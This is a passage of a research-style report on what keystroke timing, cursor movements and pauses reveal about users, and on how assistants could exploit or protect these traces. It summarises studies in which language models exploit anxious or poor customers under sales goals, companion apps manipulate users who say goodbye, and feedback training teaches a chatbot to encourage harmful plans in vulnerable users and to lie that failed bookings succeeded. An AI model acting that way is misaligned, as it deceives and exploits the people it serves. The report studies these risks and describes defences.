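| The user writes in a second language | Longer pauses within words | Inferring poor memory or little expertise |
| The user injures a hand | Slower, less even typing for weeks | Inferring a movement disorder |
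| Two people share an account | Two typing patterns that alternate | Inferring large swings in one person's state |

Studies often avoid these problems by design. For example, Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues lent a separate laptop to any participant who shared a computer. An operator can look for two alternating typing patterns on one account, but one person who sometimes types with one hand could also produce them.

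### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Among people who reported no Parkinson's disease, Iakovakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between age and the motor impairment that their software estimated from typing. With a single cut-off, healthy older people would therefore be more likely than younger ones to receive a false alarm. A cut-off for each age group would reduce that difference, but the operator would first need to know or estimate each user's age.

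White and colleagues' classifier used age and gender, which Bing had inferred from other data. Age can make predictions more accurate because Parkinson's disease is more common in older people. But two people with identical cursor movements and searches can then receive different scores, and a wrong guess about someone's age can lead to a wrong guess about their health.

Few studies have directly measured whether these inferences are wrong more often for some groups of people than for others. Park and colleagues warn that their expertise estimates could be biased against people who have motor impairments or are using unfamiliar devices, but they didn't measure the effect. Their participants were mostly university students, with an average age of 23. A system may work equally well for everyone in such a sample and still work badly for a 70-year-old with stiff fingers.

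### Whether a model gives the same rating twice

A trained classifier normally gives the same input the same score. A general language model may not, because it generates its answers partly at random. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) measured this variation in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, using 15 recorded calls to a call centre, divided into 552 segments.

The researchers gave the audio and an accurate transcript to three models: GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rated every segment four times on many metrics, including emotion, engagement and style of thinking, and the researchers compared 213 of these metrics across the models. Since the recordings and instructions stayed the same, any difference between a model's four ratings of a segment was noise from the model rather than a change in the caller.

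The researchers compared this noise with the differences between segments using the intraclass correlation. The correlation is 1 if a model gives each segment the same rating every time and the segments differ from one another. If a quarter of the variation in single ratings is noise, the correlation is 0.75. Averaging four ratings divides the noise by four, which raises the correlation to 0.92. The researchers counted 0.9 or more as excellent.

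| Test | Metrics that passed, of 213 |
|---|---|
| Excellent from a single rating in all three models | 31 |
| Excellent from a single rating, and close agreement between all three models | 9 |
| Excellent from the average of four ratings in all three models | 89 |
| Excellent from the average of four ratings, and close agreement between all three models | 19 |

The requirement that all three models pass is strict. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the excellent level on 126 metrics from a single rating, compared with 46 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the newer version was less consistent on metrics meant for personalisation, where average reliability fell from 0.98 to 0.85. An operator that updates its model would therefore need to repeat the test, because the update could change a user's profile even if the user had not changed.

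An assistant that adjusted its next reply to a single unstable rating would often be responding to noise. Krzemińska and colleagues argue that such ratings can still be useful when many conversations are analysed later, for example to study what correlates with customer satisfaction. The noise in individual ratings can average out over thousands of callers.

Consistency is also a lower standard than accuracy. The researchers had no independent measure of how the callers felt, so a model that always mislabelled slow speech as boredom could still score as consistent. The sample was small, at 52 minutes of calls, and all three models are now old. Newer models may give more consistent ratings, but those ratings could be just as wrong.

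### Raw logs and trained classifiers

An operator could paste a raw log of key presses into a language model's prompt and ask what can be inferred from it. Park and colleagues tried something similar with ExPerT, their system for estimating expertise. They gave GPT-4.1 the text of each query with one of three versions of the typing data.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
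| Text alone | 0.488 |
| Text and raw timing for each key | 0.483 |
| Text and one summary for the whole query | 0.410 |
| Text and a summary for each word | 0.398 |

The raw timings barely improved on text alone, although the summaries were calculated from the same key presses. A likely reason is that the model had to find a pattern in a long list of numbers, whereas the arithmetic behind the summaries was already done. Newer models might handle raw timings better, especially if they can write and run code to analyse the log. An operator using GPT-4.1 would have gained more from summarising the timings with a few lines of ordinary code before the prompt than from collecting finer data.

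Researchers usually train a classifier for the particular task instead. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied 62 people who wrote an announcement or advertisement with a chatbot's help. Afterwards, participants answered multiple-choice questions about individual facts in their final drafts. The classifier used cursor movements, scrolling, copying and editing to predict which facts each person would recognise.

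Simple statistics, such as how long a fact was on the screen, gave an AUC of 0.62 for people who weren't in the training data. The full system, which followed each fact from the chat into successive drafts, reached 0.81. It combined where the cursor moved near the fact, when the user acted on it, and patterns such as checking the chat before revising. When the researchers linked a user's actions only to the fact's place in the final draft, the AUC fell to 0.73, so much of the improvement came from working out which actions concerned which fact.

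Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Conventional models trained on the text alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was right 64 per cent of the time when it also used features from the cursor and from eye movements recorded by webcam. Removing the cursor features reduced accuracy more than removing the eye-movement features.

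The 64 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the parts on which they later tested the classifier. Two general language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B, scored close to 50 per cent without training on the task. The researchers attribute this to the lack of obvious errors in the replies, so their scores are weak evidence about how well such models can interpret cursor data.

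These studies don't establish whether trained classifiers are better than language models at reading traces. TraceMind and the preference study tested different predictions than ExPerT did, and Park and colleagues' main comparison didn't include a classifier trained on the same typing data.

### Gains from more data

Operators could answer many of these objections by observing people for longer, comparing each person with their own past behaviour and combining timing with text. Researchers have measured a gain from each of these methods.

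| Addition | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months of search logs instead of 6 (Parkinson's disease) | AUC | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| A separate model for each person (stress at work) | Correlation with reported stress | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Typing summaries added to text (expertise) | Average error on a five-point scale | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Cursor and eye movements added to text (preferred reply) | Correct predictions | 55% | 64% |
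| Three kinds of interaction evidence instead of one (recognised facts) | AUC | 0.75–0.78 | 0.81 |

Longer observation produced the largest gain in AUC, but the search logs contained text as well as cursor movements. People have more chances to search for a symptom over a longer period, so the result doesn't show how much 12 extra months of timing data alone would add.

Repeated tests help most when their errors are independent. In the example with 2 per cent prevalence, one flag means a 9 per cent chance of impairment. If further tests made independent errors, two flags would mean a 31 per cent chance and three would mean 68 per cent. But an unimpaired person who types slowly because of arthritis may be flagged every month for the same reason. The errors in Moon and colleagues' age estimates also persisted.

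A personal baseline can remove such lasting differences, but not the effect of a new injury or a bad night's sleep. The stress figures come from *One does not fit all*, which followed 36 office workers for eight weeks. A model trained on other people's mouse and keyboard data was almost useless for a new person. Personal models did better, and the correlation between predicted and reported stress reached 0.30 with the best combination of method and data. This figure is optimistic because the researchers selected the best combination, and even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in reported stress.

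Laboratory results had looked more promising. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, which used a simulated office, reported an F1 score of 0.625 for detecting stress from mouse and keyboard data. F1 combines the share of cases a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An F1 score isn't directly comparable with a correlation, but the weak result in real offices is a reason not to rely on the laboratory figure.

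Using timing and text together can correct mistakes made from either alone. One computer science student who rated themselves an expert asked ExPerT to "tell me everything" about two scheduling methods. The model classified the student as a novice from the text alone, but as an expert when it also had timing data showing that they typed the technical terms fluently. A chemistry beginner also typed fluently, and the model classified them as proficient from timing alone, but corrected this when it also had the text of their request.

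Imperfect guesses can be good enough when little is at stake. In a follow-up with 16 of the original participants, people rated their satisfaction with ExPerT's replies at 3.98 out of 5 when the system guessed their expertise, 4.01 when it used their self-rated expertise, and 3.59 when it used neither. Someone who gets too simple an explanation can ask for more detail, but a person whom an operator wrongly marks as cognitively impaired may never find out, and so can't correct the mistake.

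## How an assistant or agent could exploit the traces

A company that loses little by a mistake can profit from guesses about its customers that would be too unreliable for a doctor. Suppose a travel company's assistant is trying to sell cancellation insurance to someone who is booking a flight late at night. Exploiting that person's behavioural trace would take five steps:

1. Record: the page logs that the user is typing more slowly than usual and has paused over the insurance box for 20 seconds. Websites already collect data like these.
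2. Infer: software estimates that the user is tired or undecided. Experiments show that this is possible, though usually with low accuracy for one person on one evening.
3. Choose: the assistant picks the wording, moment, price or offer most likely to work on such a user. Retailers can already buy software that selects promotions from browsing behaviour, according to a staff report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025.
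4. Observe: the assistant sees whether the user buys, objects or hesitates again. The FTC staff found tools that track customers' responses to promotions, including how quickly they leave a page.
5. Update: the software keeps the result for next time. Some retail tools add each interaction to a customer's profile, but only experiments with simulated users have shown a language model learning whom to manipulate.

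Products already carry out most of these steps separately. But none of the studies and reports cited here documents a deployed assistant that used typing rhythm, cursor movements or hesitation to manipulate someone, so the full sequence remains hypothetical. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has built such an assistant, because customers aren't shown why they received an offer.

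### What an assistant adds to targeted advertising

An assistant can ask a traveller whether they worry more about illness or losing money, see the answer within seconds and base its next sentence on it. If it has a memory, it can return to the same worry a month later. An advertiser, by contrast, usually chooses among finished advertisements and learns little more than whether someone clicked.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model could fit its arguments to one person's biases and emotional weaknesses, while traditional advertising has to appeal broadly. The model could also gradually change what the person wants. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adds that a model could influence someone over long conversations in steps too small to notice, and that human reviewers would struggle to find this among so many conversations.

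These are arguments about what could happen, and the evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes one earlier study in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the number of facts in a reply mattered more. Neither result shows what an assistant would gain from adapting to a passing state such as tiredness.

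### Why a weak guess can pay

Suppose 100 of an operator's 1,000 users are susceptible to a high-pressure offer. A classifier catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Only a quarter of the flagged users are susceptible, so the classifier would be useless for diagnosis, but it could still help the operator target its offers. Making offers to the 240 flagged users would reach 60 susceptible people, compared with about 24 if the operator chose 240 users at random.

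If failed offers cost an operator nothing, it could make the offer to everyone, without a classifier. Targeting matters more when each failed offer costs a little, perhaps because it annoys the customer. If an offer earns £10 from a susceptible user and costs £1.50 in lost goodwill with anyone else, making it to all 1,000 users would lose £350, while making it only to the flagged users would earn £330. This calculation leaves out any harm to the 60 people who bought something they didn't want.

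Some guesses are too weak to be profitable. In Fang's study of doctors, a cut-off that caught half of the tired typing periods would also have flagged about 42 per cent of the alert ones. If the susceptible users in the example were the tired ones and the operator's classifier were no more accurate than this, only about 12 per cent of flagged users would be susceptible, and the operator would lose money.

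### Prices and negotiation

The FTC's findings are the best public evidence on how companies use behavioural traces to sell things. In July 2024, the agency ordered eight companies to provide information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set or target prices. Its staff reviewed documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops and online casinos.

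Some of the tools can record whether a shopper highlights a product's name with the mouse, how far they scroll and how much of a video they watch. Companies might also use mouse movements or inactivity in the browser to infer what a shopper wants. FTC staff give the example of a visitor to a betting site who lingers on the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site then shows a pop-up about popular sporting events to keep the visitor there and encourage a bet.

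That gambler and the report's other customers are invented. *Will This Be on the Exam* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, pointed out that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses. According to the FTC's press release, retailers can use mouse movements to tailor prices, but the report contains no case of someone paying more because of how they moved a mouse. Some of the companies also denied that their tools set individual prices.

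Several companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1 to 4 per cent. These are sellers' claims about whole products, which also use purchase histories, locations and competitors' prices, so the figures don't show how much cursor data contribute.

An assistant could use timing more directly when negotiating. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, human sellers cut their prices by less after a slow refusal. An assistant selling a £40 subscription could do the same, offering £32 to someone who refused at once and £36 to someone who took nine seconds. With thousands of customers, it could learn from sales how much each second of delay was worth. No study described here tested this. A buyer could hide their hesitation from the seller by having their own AI agent bargain for them, but the agent's operator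 could still see how long the buyer took to approve each price.

### Offers timed to tiredness or distress

The FTC staff also give two hypothetical examples that rely on purchases or location rather than timing. In one, a shop treats a parent who chooses fast delivery for infant formula as rushed and less sensitive to price. In the other, a company advertises stress-relief supplements to homeowners in a flooded area.

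Experiments show that language models can exploit distress when a customer mentions it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant in 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, they first found which of two options a model normally recommended, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. One airline customer, for example, had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, one model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

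The researchers also varied one sentence in the customer's message. Some simulated customers said they were very anxious or short of money, and others said the opposite. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to choose the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. The table shows the results for the nine open-source models. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more the goal raised exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the comparison customers.

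| Instructions to the model | Replies that pushed the promoted option | Extra exploitation of anxious customers | Extra exploitation of customers short of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| Sales goal | 54.1% | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Sales goal, with points for success and advice to consider the customer's fears | 69.3% | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Sales goal, hidden behind a neutral tone | 26.2% | 0.4 (not significant) | 10.2 |

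Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the promoted option and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. They tended to offer relief to anxious customers and to describe the cost as a saving or investment to those short of money. But the open-source models gave fewer exploitative replies to customers who said they understood little than to those who said they were knowledgeable.

The results also varied between developers and versions. With an ordinary sales goal, the newest Gemini model in the study exploited both kinds of vulnerability far more than the open-source average, at 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the promoted option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies under any of the instructions tested. A capable model can therefore largely avoid this behaviour, but an operator can choose a different model.

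The customers in this study were simulated, each conversation had only one reply, and two language models judged whether replies were exploitative. Real people do seem open to such influence. Jiang, Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility changed with context and wording, especially appeals to authority or emotion, and that some effects were still present a week later. If susceptibility changes from one moment to the next, an operator has a reason to try to influence users when they are most susceptible.

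Instead of relying on what a customer disclosed, an operator could guess the customer's state from timing and add a line such as "this customer seems tired" to the model's instructions. People who had disclosed nothing could then be exploited too, and the exploitation might be harder to detect. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguished exploitative sales replies from others with up to 83 per cent accuracy, partly from how the reply used the customer's disclosure. An ordinary offer sent when the customer was most tired might contain no such clue.

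### Keeping people in conversation

There is direct evidence that some deployed chatbots manipulate users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps that offer artificial friends, partners or wellness companions. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play a user for four messages, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply.

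Five of the apps answered 37.4 per cent of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon or a hint of something interesting to come. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did so. Across all six apps, the rate was 31 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then showed each person one of six replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

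| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

Much of the hint's effect came from curiosity rather than enjoyment, while the other replies tended to make people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of people who sent another message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, these tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. An operator that measured only session length would miss these reactions.

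These apps responded to a typed goodbye rather than to a pause or slower typing. But more than three-quarters of the conversations in three other sets of chatbot logs contained no recognisable goodbye. An app that also looked for shorter replies, longer gaps or a cursor moving towards the close button could act without waiting for a goodbye, much like the betting site in the FTC's example. None of the cited sources documents a companion app doing this.

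### Sorting people in hiring, credit and insurance

Software could also use a trace to decide who gets an offer at all. An employer's interview assistant might score applicants on how quickly they answer, an insurer might look for roundabout cursor movements, and a lender might treat erratic typing as a sign of poor health. The FTC staff found that some pricing companies' clients issue credit cards, and gave a hypothetical example of a bank that shows different cards to someone whose browser is set to Spanish. The example doesn't involve timing. None of the works cited here documents an employer, lender or insurer using behavioural traces to sort people by health, disability or honesty.

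Poor accuracy might not discourage an employer with many applicants. The typing test for Parkinson's disease that researchers tried in people's homes had a specificity of 0.69. If an employer used a test with that specificity to screen 200 healthy applicants for ten jobs, it would wrongly reject about 62 of them. The employer could still fill every job from the other 138.

The software would also get little feedback on these errors, because an employer never sees how well a rejected applicant would have worked, whereas a shop soon finds out whether a customer accepts an offer. The applicant may receive only a polite refusal, with no sign that typing affected the decision.

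An assistant could also sort people by disability by accident. An interview assistant that treated quick answers as a sign of confidence would give a low score to anyone who types with a switch device.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

A model can also learn to exploit people because doing so earns it reward in training. Suppose a chatbot earns a point for every thumbs-up, and 2 per cent of its users are vulnerable people who would rather hear encouragement to do something harmful. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 50 per cent of the vulnerable users and 80 per cent of everyone else. Encouragement gets one from 90 per cent of the vulnerable users and 10 per cent of everyone else.

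| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.4% |
| Encourages the vulnerable users and advises everyone else | 80.2% |

Training for approval favours the last policy, even though that policy gains less than one percentage point. A developer who looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in an experiment described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another model decided whether those users would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

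In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority approved of encouragement. The chatbot also received a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to the minority, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still treating the others appropriately. This happened even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

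The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired for a travel-booking chatbot that had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem in the therapy chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users.

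The users in these experiments were simulated, and the models were small by current standards. The clues about vulnerability were in the text, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn to use timing. But if an operator added typing speed and local time to the model's input, and tired users gave better ratings to manipulative replies, the same kind of training could teach the model to treat slow typists differently at 2 a.m., even if nobody built a fatigue detector or wrote a rule for it.

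Even without such training, a model may manipulate people to reach a goal. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read a set of cards. The model always had a hidden goal of changing or strengthening their opinion. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

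In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained such a technique when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than the cards. The model could apparently persuade people just as well with ordinary arguments.

The results differed for the other topics. On investments, instructing the model to manipulate people strengthened the existing views of more of them. On supplements, the model with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening views. A developer therefore can't judge a model's influence just by counting its manipulative phrases. The researchers did not test whether the model targeted tired or vulnerable participants.

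### The assistant's own pauses

An assistant's timing also affects how users judge its replies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful and useful than those who waited longer, although the same model wrote them all. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. An operator could therefore make a mediocre answer seem more considered by delaying it a few seconds.

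Pauses may also make people more willing to talk about themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, studied ten videos of counselling conversations to see when good listeners stay silent. They then built a chatbot that based its pauses on the content of each message. It answered requests for information immediately but waited several seconds after someone described something painful. Twenty-five people discussed career and relationship problems with this chatbot, and another 25 used a version that always answered as soon as it could.

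People found the first chatbot smoother, more interactive and more human-like. In the career conversations, they also rated it higher for listening (5.7 versus 5.1 out of 7) and emotional trust (5.5 versus 4.7). They exchanged more messages with it and used more emotional words and more words such as "I" and "my".

The pauses may not explain all of this, because the first chatbot was also instructed to ask for clarification, encourage people to continue and check in after 60 seconds of inactivity, any of which could lengthen a conversation. The researchers counted the total number of emotional words, so longer conversations would raise the count even if people revealed no more in each message. Some participants found the pauses irritating or thought the system was broken.

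More trust and disclosure could help someone who wants support, but would also benefit an operator that sells subscriptions or collects personal information. During some pauses, the chatbot displayed a message saying it was "reflecting quietly", when the delay was programmed. A user who believed the message might trust the reply more than they should.

### Helpful uses

Many of these inferences could also help the user. An assistant could offer larger buttons to someone who repeatedly misses small ones, or extend a time limit for someone who types slowly. ExPerT's estimates of users' expertise made its explanations more satisfying. An assistant that inferred a user was probably tired could suggest rereading a resignation letter in the morning before sending it, whereas a sales assistant could use the same inference to decide when to make an offer.

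An unnecessary offer of larger buttons wastes a second of the user's time, but repeated false warnings about tiredness would soon become annoying. An operator might therefore limit these warnings to decisions that are hard to reverse.

Slowing a conversation down can also prevent mistakes. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "positive friction" for pauses, questions and stated assumptions that make an exchange longer but give both sides a chance to reconsider. Before booking a hotel, for example, an assistant might say that it assumes the user wants the city centre. In tests that included simulated conversations, such steps helped AI systems understand users' goals and complete more tasks. An assistant can take these steps with every user, without guessing who is tired.

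Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that future assistants could learn each user's preferred pace from the user's reactions, which would require a personal profile. They also suggest a slider from "Efficient" to "Reflective" that would let users choose the pace themselves.

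## Technical ways to limit what a trace reveals

Data minimisation, which some laws require, means collecting only the data needed for a purpose. For example, a product that lets users set the pace with a slider doesn't need to record how they type, and its operator can't misuse timing data it never received. If a product does need timing data, its operator can process it on the user's device, keep only averages or make the recorded times less precise. Users can also run software that disguises their typing.

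These measures may hide who is typing without hiding that the person types slowly or unevenly. Researchers have mostly tested whether the measures prevent identification, so there is much less evidence on whether they prevent guesses about age, health or tiredness.

### Sending only the finished message

The strongest measure is for a chat page to send nothing until the user presses send. The operator then receives no hold times, flight times, cursor movements or deleted drafts, but the page loses features that respond to a draft, such as suggestions that change as the user types.

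The operator still learns when each message arrives. Suppose a reply finishes at 14:00:00 and the user's next message, 200 characters long, arrives 45 seconds later. Those 45 seconds include reading and thinking, so the user typed at least 4.4 characters a second, unless they pasted or dictated the text. The patients with mild cognitive impairment in Park's study averaged about 1.5 seconds per key, and at that speed 200 characters would take about five minutes. A quick answer can therefore rule out very slow typing, but a slow one proves little because the user may have been doing something else.

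An operator can estimate a user's typing speed by comparing many messages. If a user typically takes 30 seconds to send 50 characters and 60 seconds to send 200, the extra 150 characters took about 0.2 seconds each. Reading time and interruptions make this estimate rough, but over hundreds of messages it could reveal a lasting change in typing speed. The operator could prevent this by storing the date of each message but not the time, although this would make faults and misuse harder to investigate.

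### Processing on the device

An app can also analyse a trace on the user's phone and act on the result there. For example, it could enlarge its buttons for someone who keeps missing them, without sending the operator either the taps or the conclusion. If the app does send a conclusion such as "probable tremor", the operator receives the most sensitive information even without the raw data, because most people would learn more from that label than from a thousand hold times.

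A system can store data on a user's device but process it elsewhere. ChatGPT's Computer History keeps its summaries on the user's Mac, but OpenAI's servers process the recorded events. Park's research keyboard stored timings on the phone and periodically uploaded them to a cloud server when the phone was charging and on Wi-Fi.

Local processing uses the device's battery and limits the size of the model. It also makes errors harder to correct, since the operator can't see which users the model was wrong about.

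### Keeping only averages

An operator that does collect key events can reduce each session to a few averages and delete the rest. This helps protect what the user wrote, because some pairs of letters take longer to type than others, so the individual timings can hint at the text. *KeyDrown* (2017), which proposes a defence against programs that spy on typing, describes attacks that try to recover text from keystroke timing alone.

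Averages, like Precursor's aggregate records, do much less to hide the user's condition. Park's test for cognitive impairment, for example, needed only a person's average flight time. The main drawback for the operator is that it can't calculate a new measure later.

### Coarser clocks

Browsers limit the precision of the times they give to web pages to stop attacks that use tiny timing differences to read data from a computer's memory. Dehling, Koch and colleagues, in *You Are as You Type*, tested whether these limits also prevent a site from recognising people by their typing. They replayed recorded keystrokes into six browsers and had a program work out which of 28 people had typed each text.

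With the original times, the program was wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Chrome, Chromium, Edge, Firefox and Safari round times to between 0.005 and 1 millisecond by default, which made no meaningful difference. Tor Browser, which is designed for anonymity, rounds to 16.667 milliseconds, and the error rate was 3.2 per cent at most. Even when the researchers set Firefox to round to 200 milliseconds, longer than many people take between keys, the program was wrong only about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for random guessing.

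Dehling and colleagues conclude that the timing of people's typing differs by more than 20 milliseconds, and in places by more than 200, so rounding timestamps removes little of what distinguishes one person from another. Tor's limit matches the time between refreshes on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, which is about as coarse as a browser can go without disrupting video and animation.

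A site can avoid relying on the browser's clock by sending each character to its server as the user types and recording when it arrives. Search boxes that suggest queries send text this way, which is how the Bing studies measured typing speed. When Dehling and colleagues sent characters from Germany to a server in the United States, the program was wrong only 2.1 per cent of the time. Limits on the browser's clock gave no protection, but sending only the finished message would have.

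Rounding keystroke times can make a user harder to identify while leaving a trait detectable. In research on programming students that Dehling and colleagues cite, rounding the times to the nearest 500 milliseconds or grouping them into 300-millisecond ranges gave the best anonymity. *Privacy versus Information in Keystroke Latency Data* reports that such changes could make identification from typing unreliable while still letting researchers infer how much programming experience a student had. This suited the researchers, who wanted to share useful data without identifying anyone, but it would not help a user who wants to hide a trait from an operator.

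### Random delays

Software on the user's computer can also delay each key event by a random amount before passing it on. If it delays each key press and release by between 0 and 100 milliseconds, the interval between two presses is typically off by about 41 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the difference between two such delays. This error is large compared with Ana's usual interval of 140 milliseconds.

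But the error almost disappears when an analyst averages over many keystrokes. If one key press arrives 70 milliseconds late, the interval before it is 70 milliseconds too long and the interval after it 70 too short. These errors cancel, so the average depends only on the delays of the first and last presses:

error in average interval = (last delay − first delay) / number of intervals

Over 100 intervals, the error in the average is typically about 0.4 milliseconds and never more than 1 millisecond. Errors in hold times don't cancel this way, because each hold has its own press and release. They still average out, but more slowly, to about 4 milliseconds over 100 keystrokes.

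The table compares random delays with coarser clocks for someone who holds each key for 95 milliseconds. Its figures hold if the delays are independent and the clock simply rounds down.

| Measure | Typical error in one hold time | Error in average hold time over 100 keystrokes | Error in average press-to-press interval over 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that rounds to 16.667 ms | 8 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.07 ms |
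| Clock that rounds to 200 ms | 100 ms | 10 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Random delay of 0 to 100 ms | 41 ms | 4 ms | 0.4 ms |

In Park's study, the average hold times of patients and healthy people differed by 76 milliseconds. Within each group, people varied by about 25 milliseconds. If random delays added an error of 4 milliseconds, that variation would still be less than 26 milliseconds, so the delays would hardly hide the difference Park found, if it is real.

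Random delays do more to hide fine rhythm. The section on Parkinson's disease described two typists whose hold times changed by an average of 3.3 and 40 milliseconds from one key to the next. With the random delays, those averages would become about 47 and 57 milliseconds, so the difference between the typists would shrink from 37 milliseconds to 10. An analyst would need much more typing to detect that difference.

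Software that delays keystrokes by a limited time cannot completely hide how fast a person types. If it released keys at a fixed rate slower than the user typed, the backlog would keep growing, and if the rate were faster, it would run out of keys to release. Over a long text, its average output rate therefore has to match the user's typing speed.

Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, tested random delays on existing typing data. Their software had to keep the letters in order, so if it held one keystroke event for 80 milliseconds and the next came 30 milliseconds later, it had to hold the second for at least 50 milliseconds. The table gives the share of correct classifications for samples of about 123 characters, typed by 127 people answering open-ended questions.

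| Maximum delay | Average delay | Identity | Age group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| 50 ms | 26 ms | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 100 ms | 54 ms | 51% | 75% | 77% |
| 200 ms | 126 ms | 36% | 68% | 71% |
| 1,000 ms | 876 ms | 28% | 68% | 74% |

Identification became much less accurate as the delays grew, although 28 per cent is still far better than the 0.8 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy for age and gender hardly changed. Monaco and Tappert note that these guesses were close to chance to begin with, so the delays could hide little. Always guessing "male" would have been right 68 per cent of the time across their three datasets. The age guesses may have been further above chance, because the larger age group made up only 51 per cent of those datasets. The result for age fits the calculation above, but a proper test would use a trait that typing reveals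 clearly.

Kloak, a free program for Linux, adds random delays to everything a person types. The default maximum delay of 100 milliseconds reduces identification accuracy by about 20 to 30 per cent, according to vmonaco in *kloak*. A longer delay gives more protection but makes the keyboard feel slow. The program doesn't disguise writing style, editing habits or the repeat rate of a held-down key.

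Kloak is also less effective if the observer built the user's profile while the program was running, because it makes each person's typing look different from usual without making users look alike. A lone user of such software might also stand out. The original developer no longer maintains the program and refers people to a version supported by Whonix, an operating system for anonymous internet use. *Whonix 18 Testing Rewrites Kloak for Wayland Protection* reports that in November 2025 Whonix released a complete rewrite for testing.

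Migdal and Rosenberger's *Keystroke Dynamics Anonymization System* aims to limit profiling as well as identification. That is closer to what an assistant's users would need, since the operator usually knows their names already.

### Differential privacy

Random delays make inference harder without guaranteeing how hard. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a program that calculates a statistic and adds random noise. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

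P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

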